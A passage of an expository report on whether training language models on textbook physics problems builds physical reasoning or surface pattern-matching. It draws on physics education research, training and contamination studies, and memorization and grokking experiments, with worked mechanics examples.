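# Can training on textbook problems teach a language model to reason about physics?

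## Textbook problems, their surface form and the physics beneath

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. Most of what it learns about physics comes from the textbooks, lecture notes, research papers, forum answers, and many exercises with worked solutions in that collection. Models now do well on such exercises. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (Bralin and Rebello, 2026), OpenAI's small model o4-mini solved about 90% of a set of end-of-chapter problems from a standard undergraduate textbook.

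Researchers disagree about what that success consists of. A model that trains on enough solved problems may learn physics itself, so that it can choose the principles that fit a situation and derive an answer from them, or it may learn to recognise kinds of problem and reproduce the usual solution to each. Scores alone are not enough to tell which. The strongest models also train on far more than textbook problems, so even if they do reason about physics, the textbook problems may not be the cause.

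Here, a homework-style problem is a short question that gives all the data needed and has one checkable answer. Education researchers also call these story problems, because a shallow story surrounds the mathematics, as Bralin and Rebello (2025) explain in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*. A well-known fault of the format is that students can get through an exercise by looking for a formula with the right symbols and putting the numbers in, a habit known as plug-and-chug.

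Physics courses still use the format. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, thought that students learn the theory by solving problems, whereas the usual justification is that problems give them practice in applying theory they have already learned from the chapter. In his account, Newton's second law, f = ma, is only the sketch of a law. For a falling stone it becomes mg = m·d²s/dt², for a simple pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −ml·d²θ/dt², and for a gyroscope it takes a form in which f = ma is hard to recognise. A student cannot work out from f = ma alone what the forces, masses and accelerations are in a new case. Kuhn noted that students regularly report understanding a chapter perfectly but getting stuck on the problems until they found a way to see the new problem as like one they had already solved.

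Kuhn saw the same thing in the history of mechanics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gathers just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and came to see the ball as like a pendulum bob. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of such bobs, and Daniel Bernoulli found a way to treat water flowing out of a tank as like Huygens's pendulum. A single law covers all of these cases, but Kuhn thought that stating it in words was nearly useless to anyone who had never worked the problems. He did allow that a student who has already worked a great many problems may gain only facility from doing more. If Kuhn is right, seeing one problem as like another is a large part of knowing physics, so a critic cannot dismiss a language model merely for doing the same and has to examine which similarities it uses.

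### Three problems

Take g, the acceleration due to gravity, as 10 m/s².

- (A) A block starts from rest and slides down a frictionless 30° incline 2.5 m long. Find its final speed.
- (B) A block slides down a 30° incline at constant speed. Find the coefficient of friction.
- (C) A pendulum bob starts from rest 1.25 m above its lowest point. Find its speed at that point.

In A, the block drops 2.5 × sin 30° = 1.25 m. There is no friction, and the incline does no work because it pushes at right angles to the motion. All the potential energy the block loses therefore becomes kinetic energy, so mgh = ½mv². The mass cancels, leaving v = √(2gh) = √25 = 5 m/s. In C, a string replaces the incline. It also pulls at right angles to the motion, and the drop is again 1.25 m, so the speed is again 5 m/s if we ignore air resistance.

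B needs a different method because the block moves at constant speed. The forces along the slope must balance, so mg sin 30° = μmg cos 30°, and the friction coefficient μ is tan 30°, or 0.577. Setting the potential energy lost equal to the kinetic energy gained would be wrong here, since the block gains no speed and friction turns the lost energy into heat. So A looks like B but has the same solution as C.

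A student can also solve A using forces. The acceleration along the incline is g sin 30° = 5 m/s², so v² = 2as = 2 × 5 × 2.5 = 25. The formula v² = 2as holds only for constant acceleration, and the bob in C does not have constant acceleration because the pull along its arc weakens as it nears the bottom. A solver who uses the formula on both problems without knowing this condition will get A right and C wrong, so a test with only A would not reveal the mistake.

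Surface form is what a problem looks like: its objects, wording, numbers and layout. Deep structure is the physical principles and conditions that determine how to solve it. Both terms go back to *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981), which found that novices tend to sort problems by surface form and experts by deep structure. In that paper, deep structure meant the law that applies to a problem. The definition here adds the conditions under which the law applies, because changing a word or two can alter them. Replacing "frictionless" in A with a friction coefficient of 0.2, for example, lowers the final speed to about 4.0 m/s. Deep structure also depends on the question asked. Chi and colleagues wrote a pair of problems that were identical except for the question. Similarly, if A asked how hard the incline pushes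 on a 2 kg block, the solver would have to balance forces at right angles to the slope (which gives about 17 N) instead of using energy conservation.

Pattern-matching means choosing a solution because the problem's surface form resembles problems already seen, while physical reasoning means choosing principles because their conditions hold in the situation and deriving the answer from them. Pattern-matching is hard to detect because it often gives the right answer. For example, someone who answers every question about a smooth incline with √(2gh) will score well on a chapter full of such problems.

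### Reasoning as something a solver can do

These definitions mention why a solver chooses a principle, but Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose a way to test understanding without looking inside the solver. They treat scientific understanding as an ability to perform certain tasks, and they leave out inner representations, the feeling of understanding, and consciousness. Teachers similarly set exams to find out whether students understand mechanics. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that language models don't understand anything because they don't reason as human or animal brains do. Barman and colleagues reply that nobody has shown why understanding could not come about through a different mechanism. One can accept their approach to testing without taking a side in that dispute.

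Their proposed tests have three levels. Applied to problem C, a what-question asks for the relevant facts, such as the height of the drop. A why-question asks for an explanation, such as why the mass of the bob makes no difference. Questions at the top level ask how things would be under other circumstances. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the bob would pass its lowest point at about 2 m/s, and if the bob swung through oil, the method would fail. Answering top-level questions requires knowing where an explanation stops applying, so they bear most directly on the difference between reasoning and pattern-matching.

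Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a correct final answer does not show whether a model reached it by memorization, comprehension or reasoning. Memorization is near-exact recall of a text. What they call comprehension is the completion of familiar patterns, which still works when a problem is paraphrased or slightly changed. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what the search has found so far. They therefore want researchers to check whether the written steps are valid and whether they really led to the answer.

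That advice is sensible, but it is of limited help with textbook physics, because the derivation of √(2gh) from energy conservation is also standard textbook material, and a model could reproduce it as easily as the answer. A firmer test is to compare many answers. A solver reasons about physics to the extent that its answers stay right when only the surface of a problem changes, and change correctly when the deep structure changes. Reasoning is therefore a matter of degree, and no fixed set of problems can establish it, because a solver that remembered enough solutions would pass. The problems have to differ from the training material, and the tester has to know how they differ.

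### Five steps of transfer

Transfer is success on problems that differ from the training problems in a stated way. If a model has trained on problem A and many others like it, we can group new problems into five levels, from least to most different from those.

1. New numbers. The incline is 10 m long, so the block drops 5 m and reaches 10 m/s. A remembered formula is enough.
2. A new setting for the same principle. Problem C is one example and Bernoulli's tank is another: water leaves a small hole 1.25 m below the surface at 5 m/s, if friction is negligible.
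3. A new combination of principles. The block from A hits an equal block at the foot of the incline and sticks to it, and the pair slides up a second smooth slope. Conservation of momentum gives 2.5 m/s after the collision, and conservation of energy then gives a climb of 0.31 m. A solver who applies conservation of mechanical energy from start to finish gets 0.63 m, because half of that energy goes into heat and deformation when the blocks collide.
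4. Changed laws. The tester invents a law of motion, and the solver has to work out what follows from it, even where the remembered textbook answer says otherwise.
5. A situation whose idealisation and data are not given. How fast is a child going at the bottom of a playground slide? The solver has to estimate the height, decide whether friction matters (it does) and whether the child's shape does, and judge how far to trust the result.

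The order is based on distance from ordinary practice, and problems further from it are not necessarily harder. A one-line question that uses an invented law may be easier than a long chain of collisions under Newton's laws.

When a test changes the laws of physics, its numbers must be chosen so that the new laws and the real ones give different answers. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) includes a world with the law F = mv, in which force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, much as in Aristotle's mechanics. If the block in A keeps its ordinary weight and obeys this law, it moves at a steady speed of g sin 30°, which is numerically 5, however long the incline is. Newton's laws also happen to give 5 when the incline is 2.5 m long, so a correct answer wouldn't show which law the model had used. At 10 m, Newton's laws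 give 10 and the invented law still gives 5.

The last step is the closest to what physicists do at work. In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) list the skills specific to physics, roughly in order of how reliable current models are at them. Applying formulas to well-structured problems is at the top, and making justified approximations is at the bottom. One of their examples is sin θ ≈ θ, which holds for small angles and is used to derive the usual formula for a pendulum's period. If the string in problem C is 2.5 m long, the bob starts 60° from the vertical, where the approximation is off by about a fifth. A textbook problem would normally say "small oscillations", so the student wouldn't have to decide whether the approximation is justified.

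### How the problems get into a model

Training has three stages that matter here. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a model whose developers published all of its training data, which is rare. It was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), including text from academic PDFs. The Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) was pretrained on about 8.2 trillion, from web text, code, books, science and mathematics, and text generated by other models. Some developers now also create textbooks to train on. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, built a pipeline that assembled 686,000 textbooks from existing web documents. At this stage, the model learns to predict a worked solution as it would any other text, whether or not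 the solution is correct.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to reproduce given solutions. In *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) made a dataset for this from 12,800 university textbooks, 1,685 of them on physics. One language model extracted questions and their answers, and another filled in missing information and steps. The dataset includes 41,443 physics questions. A model trained on them can improve by learning the derivations or by learning how solutions to each kind of problem usually go, and the target text is the same either way.

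In reinforcement learning with checked answers, the model writes its own solutions and earns a reward when the final answer is right. In *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026), the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt scores 1 if its answer matches the key, with a tolerance of 1% for numbers, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Homework-style problems suit this method because they have one checkable answer. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) applies this kind of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, and its pool of mathematics and physics problems includes 8,967 with answers that a program can check. The reward does not depend on how the model reaches its answer. For problem A, an attempt that ends in 5 m/s scores 1 whether it used energy conservation, the constant-acceleration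 formula or the incorrect formula F = mv.

All this practice material makes the result harder to test because of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. If problem A and its solution were in the training data, the model may have recalled "5 m/s" rather than worked it out. Bralin and Rebello wrote of their own 2025 test of an OpenAI model that the model's training data may contain so many introductory story problems that high accuracy should not be surprising.

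Developers usually look for contamination by searching for runs of words that a training text and a test question share, which misses paraphrases. Yang searched three public sets of training problems this way and found no overlap with six physics tests. A fuller audit, which compared the meaning of problems and had a language model judge the close pairs, found that one of the three sets contained 134 near-copies of test problems, either paraphrased or with different numbers. Fan and colleagues dropped 5,446 physics questions, nearly 12% of those they had at that point, because a language model judged them to be paraphrases of questions in well-known tests.

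Training on near-copies of some test questions can also raise a model's scores on the rest of the test. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on items that matched half of a test in content but not in wording. Scores on the other half rose too, by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on related tests mostly did not. The tests covered programming and logic puzzles, and some of the related tests made poor comparisons, so the size of the effect in physics is unknown. Still, a model can evidently get better at a particular test without getting much better at the subject.

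There is no clear boundary between contamination and teaching. A training problem with a 10 m incline is ordinary practice for problem A, but also a near-copy of it with different numbers. Nwadike and colleagues compare two imagined models, one trained on three problems of some kind and the other on 10,000. The fourth problem may still require reasoning, while the 10,001st can be closer to applying a memorized routine. A correct answer is therefore better evidence of reasoning from the first model than from the second, but outsiders can't see most models' training data to tell which case applies.

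## The case that homework teaches problem forms

Physics teachers have long worried that some students solve problems without understanding them, and education researchers have studied the question for more than forty years. People who doubt that textbook problems can teach a model to reason rely heavily on this research, though some of its findings are better established than others.

### What students see in a problem

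Chi and colleagues asked eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 problems by how they would solve them. The problems came from a standard textbook, three from each of eight chapters. The students had no pencil or paper, so they had to sort the problems without working them out.

The PhD students and undergraduates both made between eight and nine piles on average, but they sorted the problems differently. Six of the eight PhD students had a pile for energy principles, and six had one for momentum. Among the undergraduates, six had a pile for springs, four for inclined planes and three for pulleys. The PhD students took about 45 seconds per problem, compared with 30 for the undergraduates, perhaps because they had to work out more about a problem before placing it.

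Next, the researchers put together 20 problems in which the same objects appeared under different laws. One novice described a pile of two force problems and two energy problems as "Always a block of some mass hanging down". He also filed two momentum problems under conservation of energy because their stories mentioned energy. A fourth-year physics major was somewhere in between. He sorted by principle, but then split the force problems by whether they had pulleys, springs or ramps. Chi and colleagues describe only a handful of individual sorters here, so this part of the paper is closer to a set of case studies.

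Their third study bears on problem A, the block on the smooth incline. Two experts and two novices each had three minutes to say everything they could about inclined-plane problems. One expert's remarks amounted to rules for choosing a method: if the plane is smooth, use conservation of mechanical energy, and if it isn't, use the work done by friction. The novices also knew a lot about inclined planes. One mentioned the angle, the mass of the block and the coefficients of friction, but he said only that a frictionless plane makes the problem simpler, without saying what method to use.

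In the last study, two physicists and two novices with A grades in mechanics explained how they would approach each problem. In one, a block of mass M falls from a height X onto a spring. One physicist thought of energy conservation as soon as she read that the block was dropped from a height. She then checked that there was a clear before and after and that nothing dissipated energy. If X is the height above the top of the spring, her approach leads to Mg(X + x) = ½kx², where k is the stiffness of the spring and x is its greatest compression. A novice connected falling with F = Mg and springs with F = −kx, and set the two forces equal. That gives a compression of Mg/k, where the block could rest on the spring. A falling block overshoots that point and compresses the spring at least twice as far.

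When eight novices and eight experts (graduate students) circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, they chose largely the same ones. The experts inferred more from those words, for example that "neglecting friction" can mean that no outside force acts.

### A less tidy split

Eight people in each group is a small sample, and later studies found a less clear division. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, gave 25 problems to 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and 7 professors. Only seven of Chi's problems survive, and one class of 109 students received them. On those seven, 19% of the class used a category for ramps, compared with half of Chi's undergraduates on the full set. In the same class, 31% used a category for energy principles, which none of Chi's undergraduates had done. Mason and Singh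 suggest that Chi's volunteers may have forgotten part of a physics course they had finished some time before.

A category counted as good if it named the principles that solve the problem. Students in a calculus-based course put 34.4% of the problems into good categories, compared with 18.7% for students in an algebra-based course. The calculus students overlapped heavily with the graduate students, who were closer to them than to the professors. So Chi's "experts", who were graduate students, may not have been very expert, and it makes little sense to call a whole class novices. But even the calculus students named the right principles for only about a third of the problems.

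Sorting can also understate what students know. One student told Mason and Singh that he preferred "friction" as a category because "force" seemed vague and covered too many problems. A student like that may still know that Newton's second law applies.

Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, informally asked colleagues about attempts to repeat Chi's result and concluded that most fail and that the failures go unpublished. In their own test, 18 professors and 23 novices sorted 50 problems, and most of the variation had to do with differences in sorting style that were independent of expertise.

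They also describe a repetition by Veldhuis, with 94 introductory students and 20 professors, that may explain some of the failures. Veldhuis could draw no conclusion from one set of problems modelled on Chi's or from another of ordinary end-of-chapter problems. The expected difference appeared only in sets that crossed each surface feature with each principle. One explanation is that in ordinary textbook problems the objects and the principles go together so often that people who look at either will make similar piles. That would be bad news for anyone who wants to use ordinary textbook problems to find out how a student, or a language model, chooses a method. (Researchers have since given a sorting test to GPT-5.)

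Surface form affects experts too. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989) asked experts and novices whether pairs of mechanics problems would have similar solutions. The experts relied mainly on deep structure, but surface similarity clearly made their judgments worse. The novices relied mainly on surface features, though they could use deep structure under certain conditions.

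Mason and Singh's professors made mistakes of this kind too. When the researchers asked some of them to reconsider or to outline a solution, they corrected themselves. Mason and Singh also cite an earlier study in which many physics professors at Berkeley said that a pendulum bob has no acceleration at its lowest point. That is true of a block oscillating on a spring, which a pendulum resembles. But the bob in problem C passes the lowest point at 5 m/s on a 2.5 m string, so its acceleration there is v²/r = 25/2.5 = 10 m/s² upwards, and the string must pull with twice the bob's weight. These professors presumably knew Newton's laws, so a language model that makes the same mistake may still have learned the principle. It would be worth checking whether the model corrects itself when it works through the problem in full.

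### A thousand problems later

How students sort problems is only indirect evidence of what homework does for them. *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems* (Kim and Pak, 2002) examined the effect of practice more directly. The students estimated that they had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, with an average of about 1,500. They had little trouble with formulas and mathematics but still had many of the well-known misunderstandings of basic mechanics. The number of problems a student had solved correlated only weakly with their understanding of the concepts. According to *A Framework for Understanding the Impact of Integrating Conceptual and Quantitative Reasoning* (2025), the students often answered conceptual questions from gut feeling, without invoking a principle.

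This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view, though I would not put it as strongly as the title does.

Few people know how many problems they have solved, and errors in their estimates would make any real correlation look weaker. Everyone in the study had also solved at least 300 problems. If students learn most from the first few hundred problems, comparing people who solved 300 with people who solved 2,900 would not show it. This possibility is consistent with Kuhn's remark, which is about students who have already worked a great many problems.

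Results from whole courses point the same way. The Force Concept Inventory tests Newtonian ideas with 30 multiple-choice questions that require no calculation. *Teaching vs. learning*, a review of research on physics problem solving, cites Richard Hake's study of 62 courses with 6,542 students, in which traditional teaching by lecture and homework raised scores on this test relatively little. The traditional courses combined both, so Hake's figures can't separate the effect of homework from that of lectures.

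Someone who misunderstands force can still get the right answers. Mahajan (2005) offers an explanation in *Observations on teaching first-year physics*, based on tutorials with ten students at Cambridge. They were very good students, averaging 27.5 out of 30 on the Force Concept Inventory before lectures began, but they had memorised rules that are often true and did not know when those rules fail.

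One rule was that the normal force, the push of a surface on an object, equals the object's weight mg. Mahajan asked what a scale reads when it and the person standing on it accelerate down a smooth 30° slope. Their acceleration along the slope is g sin 30°, or g/2, and its downward part is half of that, g/4, so the scale supplies only m(g − g/4) = 3mg/4. A few students reasoned their way to 3mg/4, but most answered mg. Mahajan also asked about the forces on a steel ball at the instant it comes to rest during a bounce. Many students again drew an upward force of mg, but the real force is around 10,000 times that.

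The students also knew that circular motion involves some force equal to mv²/r. Textbook problems often give the force, the mass and the radius and ask for the speed, which takes only algebra. In a typical exercise about a spinning fairground ride, the students correctly found how fast it must turn to keep a rider from sliding down the wall. But when they drew the forces on the rider, they added one that pushed outwards, although the wall pushes the rider inwards. These are one teacher's observations of ten people, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They do show that even strong students can get the right answer with a wrong idea of the physics.

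Richard Feynman told a better-known story of this kind in his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). His students in Brazil could recite that light reflected from a surface at a certain angle is polarised, and could give the direction, but didn't realise that this applied to the light from the bay outside the window. The story is an illustration and shouldn't count as evidence, because Feynman was recalling it decades later and the students had memorised statements more than they had practised exercises. Researchers have since looked for a similar gap between language models' ability to define a concept and their ability to use it.

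### From students to language models

Even if these findings about students are all right, they don't prove anything about a language model. Students and models differ in at least three important ways, and it is hard to predict whether those differences make the findings more or less likely to apply to models.

A student can't memorise 1,500 solutions, so relies on a few rough rules. A model can store far more, which might let it use a separate routine for each kind of problem. It also gets far more practice, since the MegaScience dataset alone has about 28 times as many physics questions as the average student in Kim and Pak's study had solved. It will therefore meet more problems where a rule such as "the normal force is mg" fails, and training will penalise the rule each time.

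Students and models may also go wrong for different reasons. Mahajan's students knew the standard answer that falling objects land together whatever their mass. But when asked about objects rolling down a slope, two of them argued that moment of inertia is like mass and that heavier objects fall faster. Students get such beliefs from everyday life, and problem sets may not correct them. A model has no everyday experience of falling objects, although it has trained on plenty of text by people who hold these beliefs. Research on students therefore gives a reason to expect similar errors from models, but we have to test models to find out whether they make them.

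Training rewards a language model for producing the expected text or answer. Textbook problems fall into a small number of types, and a problem's surface form usually reveals its type. A model could therefore learn to match surface forms to solutions and score well without using the physical principles involved.

The most secure claim is that training rewards a model for its output, regardless of how it produced that output. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability p to each possible next token, and training reduces the sum of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. If a worked solution continues with "5" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. The penalty is the same however the model arrived at the probability. Reinforcement learning with checked answers likewise bases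 the reward only on the final answer.

If two methods give the same outputs on all the training problems, the training objective cannot favour one over the other. The objective does not penalise reasoning with physics, and a model that has to predict solutions to thousands of problems with new numbers may do best by working them out. Which method it learns depends on which is easier for it. One experiment tests whether a model that predicts orbits well has also learned the underlying law.

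The claim that textbook problems cluster also has decent support. In Chi's first study, PhD students made 61% of their placements in just four categories: Newton's second law, energy, momentum and angular motion. But these categories are principles, and sorting by them is already part of what an expert does. A solver that goes by appearance needs to have seen the particular combination of objects and question before, and there are many more combinations than principles. Ten principles make 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples. Mason and Singh included a problem based on the ballistic pendulum, in which a collision is followed by an upward swing, so the solver needs conservation of momentum and then conservation of energy. Most of the calculus students and many of the graduate students put it under only one of these two principles. Problems that combine principles are therefore a harder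 test of the view than single-principle exercises, at least until the combinations become standard, as the ballistic pendulum has.

One of Chi's physicists named her first candidate principle after reading, on average, only a fifth of each problem, which suggests that surface form gives the type away. Veldhuis's difficulty with ordinary problem sets is also consistent with this. But it is hard to decide what counts as surface. "Frictionless" and "at constant speed" are words on the page like any others, but they also state the conditions that determine whether to use energy conservation or a balance of forces. A model that responds only to "block" and "incline" will confuse problems A and B. If it also responds correctly to "frictionless", to "constant speed" and to what the question asks for, in combinations it has never seen, it is doing much of what this report means by physical reasoning.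 The argument is strongest against a model that relies on a few crude cues, and it weakens as the cues become finer and the model combines them more flexibly.

That leaves the conclusion that a model could score well without the principle. Mahajan's students show that people can do this on some standard exercises, though they may still lose marks by it. In a second experiment, Hardiman and colleagues compared novices with the same amount of experience and found that those who used principles more also scored higher in problem solving. So even among beginners, principles seem to help on the kind of test where a problem's appearance is supposed to be enough.

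How much surface cues help a solver depends on the test. Suppose the objects and wording point to the right method in 90 out of 100 textbook problems and mislead in the other ten. A solver that relies entirely on these cues and makes no algebra mistakes gets 90 right. A solver that always chooses the right principle but makes an algebra mistake in one problem out of ten also gets 90. On the ten misleading problems alone, the first solver gets none right and the second gets about nine.

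## The case that solving problems builds physical understanding

A solver that relies on cues needs one for every kind of problem, which is easy enough when a chapter contains only a few kinds. One argument for learning from problems is that a learner facing far more kinds will do best by learning general rules, because remembered answers won't cover them all. Kuhn makes a separate argument about how working problems teaches students to recognize similarities between situations.

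### Too many problems to remember

Imagine a set of exercises in which a block passes through four components in a row, and the question is how fast it is moving at the end. The author has 20 kinds of component to choose from. For a block of mass m moving at speed v, four of them might be:

- a spring of stiffness k, compressed by x, pushes the block forward and adds kx²/m to v²;
- a smooth slope of height h takes the block down and adds 2gh to v²;
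- a second block of mass M sticks to the first, so the speed drops to mv/(m + M) and the mass grows to m + M;
- a rough floor of length d, with friction coefficient μ, takes 2μgd off v².

A spring of stiffness 100 N/m, compressed by 0.3 m, launches a 1 kg block from rest at 3 m/s. The block slides down a slope 0.8 m high and reaches 5 m/s, taking g = 10 m/s². It then sticks to a stationary block of equal mass, and the pair moves at 2.5 m/s. Friction over one metre of floor with μ = 0.2 slows the pair to 1.5 m/s. If the block crosses the floor before the collision, the final speed is about 2.3 m/s, so a solver has to track the order of the events as well as which events occur.

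With repeats allowed, 20 components make 20⁴ = 160,000 chains of four. If each component has one free number with 100 possible values, each chain has 100 million versions, which makes 16 trillion problems in total.

A model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network, could store fewer than one in 5,000 of the 16 trillion answers. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, where there is nothing to learn except the strings themselves. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. An answer to three significant figures takes about 10 bits, so storing all the answers would take about 44 trillion parameters. By contrast, the reusable procedure consists of 20 short rules and the habit of carrying the speed and mass forward from each component to the next.

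The count is weaker evidence against a model that stores a formula for each chain. At a generous 100 bits per formula, 160,000 formulas would fit into about 4.4 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. But each extra link multiplies the number of formulas by 20. Storing the formulas for chains of eight would take over 700 billion parameters, though the list of rules would stay the same length.

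Arora and Goyal make a similar argument about language in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They suppose that understanding a text takes several basic skills at once, and that each skill probably appears in a model's training text. Ten thousand skills make about 400 trillion sets of four, far too many for the training text to include them all. A model that can handle even a tenth of the sets must therefore handle some that were not in that text. Their theory assumes that texts combine skills at random, but textbook problems don't, since springs, for instance, usually come with a few standard questions.

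*Skill-Mix* (2023) applies this kind of count to GPT-4, which had to write about a given topic using several given language skills. With common skills left out, it earned full marks about 12% of the time for five skills and 8% for six. If each skill and each topic turns up in 1% of sentences, a collection of 10 billion sentences would contain a particular set of five skills on a particular topic 0.01 times on average, so most of GPT-4's successful combinations would be new. The calculation multiplies frequencies, so it would underestimate how many combinations the training text contained if certain skills tend to appear together.

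Some researchers build variety into the training problems from the start. For *Physics of Language Models*, which is about school mathematics despite its title, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model of about 100 million parameters on problems with more than 90 trillion possible solution templates.

Real sets of homework problems are much smaller. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 41,443 physics questions in the MegaScience dataset would fit into about 12 million parameters, even if each solution took 1,000 bits. A large model could therefore store them all without learning rules to save space. Pretraining text, however, can far exceed what a model can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, which can store about 3.6 gigabytes, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. In their experiments on real text, models memorised until they were full and then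 began to learn reusable patterns. Pretraining therefore probably produces some general learning, but a model could save space by learning patterns in grammar or geography and still memorise the standard physics solutions.

A stored answer helps a model only if the same problem appears again, and Arora and Goyal note that pretraining often uses each piece of text only once or a few times. A problem that appears only once in training is as new to the model as a test question would be.

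### Cost and speed

A model with spare capacity may still learn the general procedure if training favours it for some other reason, such as the penalty on large parameters that many training methods include. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) analyse training that minimises the prediction error plus α·½‖θ‖², where θ stands for all the parameters and α sets the size of the penalty. They suppose that a network can contain two mechanisms that both fit the training examples. One memorises the examples and has to change with nearly every new one, so it needs larger parameters as the amount of data grows. The other is general and can handle new examples without larger parameters. Beyond a critical number of examples, the general mechanism needs smaller parameters than the memorising one, and training shifts towards it.

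This theory explains why some small networks memorise their training examples long before they start to get new ones right, a delay known as grokking. It also led Varma and colleagues to make the odd prediction that a network already using the general solution would lose it if training continued on too few examples. Their experiment later confirmed the prediction, which is good evidence for the theory, at least in small networks on simple tasks.

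Whether a model memorises or finds a general solution also depends on which it can learn faster. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small models on division in arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Some of the models had ample room to memorise the training examples but went straight to the general solution because it was quicker to learn. However, larger models memorise faster. By Song and Ye's fitted curve, memorising takes about 37 passes through the data if the data would fill a tenth of the model's capacity, and about 3,100 if it would fill half. By that reasoning, a model is most likely to memorise first when it is very large and the set of exercises is small.

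Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found a similar race in a network that could either recall an item's label or look for the same item earlier in the question. The network recalled labels when there were far fewer than 10,000 items and searched the question when there were far more. Near the boundary, runs that differed only in their random starting point ended up using one method or the other, with little in between. Nguyen and Reddy attribute the switch to how fast each part of the network learns rather than to limited capacity.

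### Where variety falls short

Varied problems can teach a model rules only if the training set contains enough variety, no simpler feature of the problems predicts the answer, and the model can carry out the procedure.

How much variety a model needs depends on the task and the training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), models had to work out the relation between sets of numbers from a few examples. Those trained on about 33,000 relations handled new ones as well as a standard statistical method did. But Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues found in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) that models trained with a moderate amount of variety generalised at first but shifted to memorising as training continued. Fine-tuning that repeats a modest set of exercises many times could have the same problem.

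On the other hand, variety may matter little to a model that already has the skill. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that training on one solution to each of 50 problems worked about as well as training on five solutions to each of 10. Fifty examples are probably too few to teach a language model to reason from scratch, so they may have brought out an ability it acquired in pretraining.

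A more serious difficulty is that a model may learn shortcuts instead of reasoning. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that crude rules could answer many of the questions they studied about what characters in a story believe. Training raised a model's accuracy from 62% to about 95% on one set of questions, ExploreToM, but lowered it from 44% to about 35% on another, Hi-ToM. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checked answers both had this effect. Hi-ToM is an imperfect test, because one rule about where an object was when a character left the scene answers 95% of its questions correctly. Even so, a model that had learned to reason about beliefs should not have got worse at it.

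Computer-generated problem sets can exclude many shortcuts. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes logic problems with random strings for properties, new names in every problem, and shuffled facts and answer options. Textbooks do almost the opposite, since a chapter on energy contains mostly energy problems.

A model can also meet the other conditions and still fail. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave BERT, an early language model, simple logic problems, each with a list of facts and rules and a statement to prove. By setting BERT's parameters by hand, they got it to solve every problem, which showed that it could represent the correct procedure. They then trained it in the ordinary way on hundreds of thousands of problems from a generator that could produce any problem of this kind. The trained model scored 95.5% on six-step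 problems from that generator, but only 57.3% on six-step problems from a second generator that followed the same logic and picked problems differently. Guessing would give about 50%.

BERT had picked up statistical cues. For example, a statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules, whatever those rules are. Zhang and colleagues argue that such cues are a natural part of logic problems and too numerous to remove. Physics problems may be less vulnerable to this, since a cue that helps a model guess between true and false does not give it a speed to three figures. Current models can also write out the speed after each component, whereas BERT had to answer in one step. Still, the experiment shows that a learner can have the capacity to carry out a procedure, and train on plenty of varied problems, without learning the procedure.

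Even a solver that handled every new chain of components might have learned the 20 rules as separate facts about springs, slopes and floors. If so, it couldn't solve a problem in which a pendulum bob replaced the block. To do that, it would have to see that the bob on its string is like the block on its slope. Kuhn thought that problems teach this ability to see similarities.

### Kuhn on learning by example

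Some of Kuhn's versions of f = ma are harder to derive than others. A falling stone is easy because its weight is the only force and points along its path. For a pendulum, the student has to consider motion along the arc and notice that the string pulls at right angles to it, so the tension doesn't enter the equation. The part of the weight that acts along the arc is mg sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical. If the string has length l, the acceleration along the arc is l·d²θ/dt². The weight pulls the bob back towards the middle, which gives the minus sign in mg sin θ = −ml·d²θ/dt². For two bodies on connected springs, the law becomes a pair of equations, each containing the positions of both bodies.

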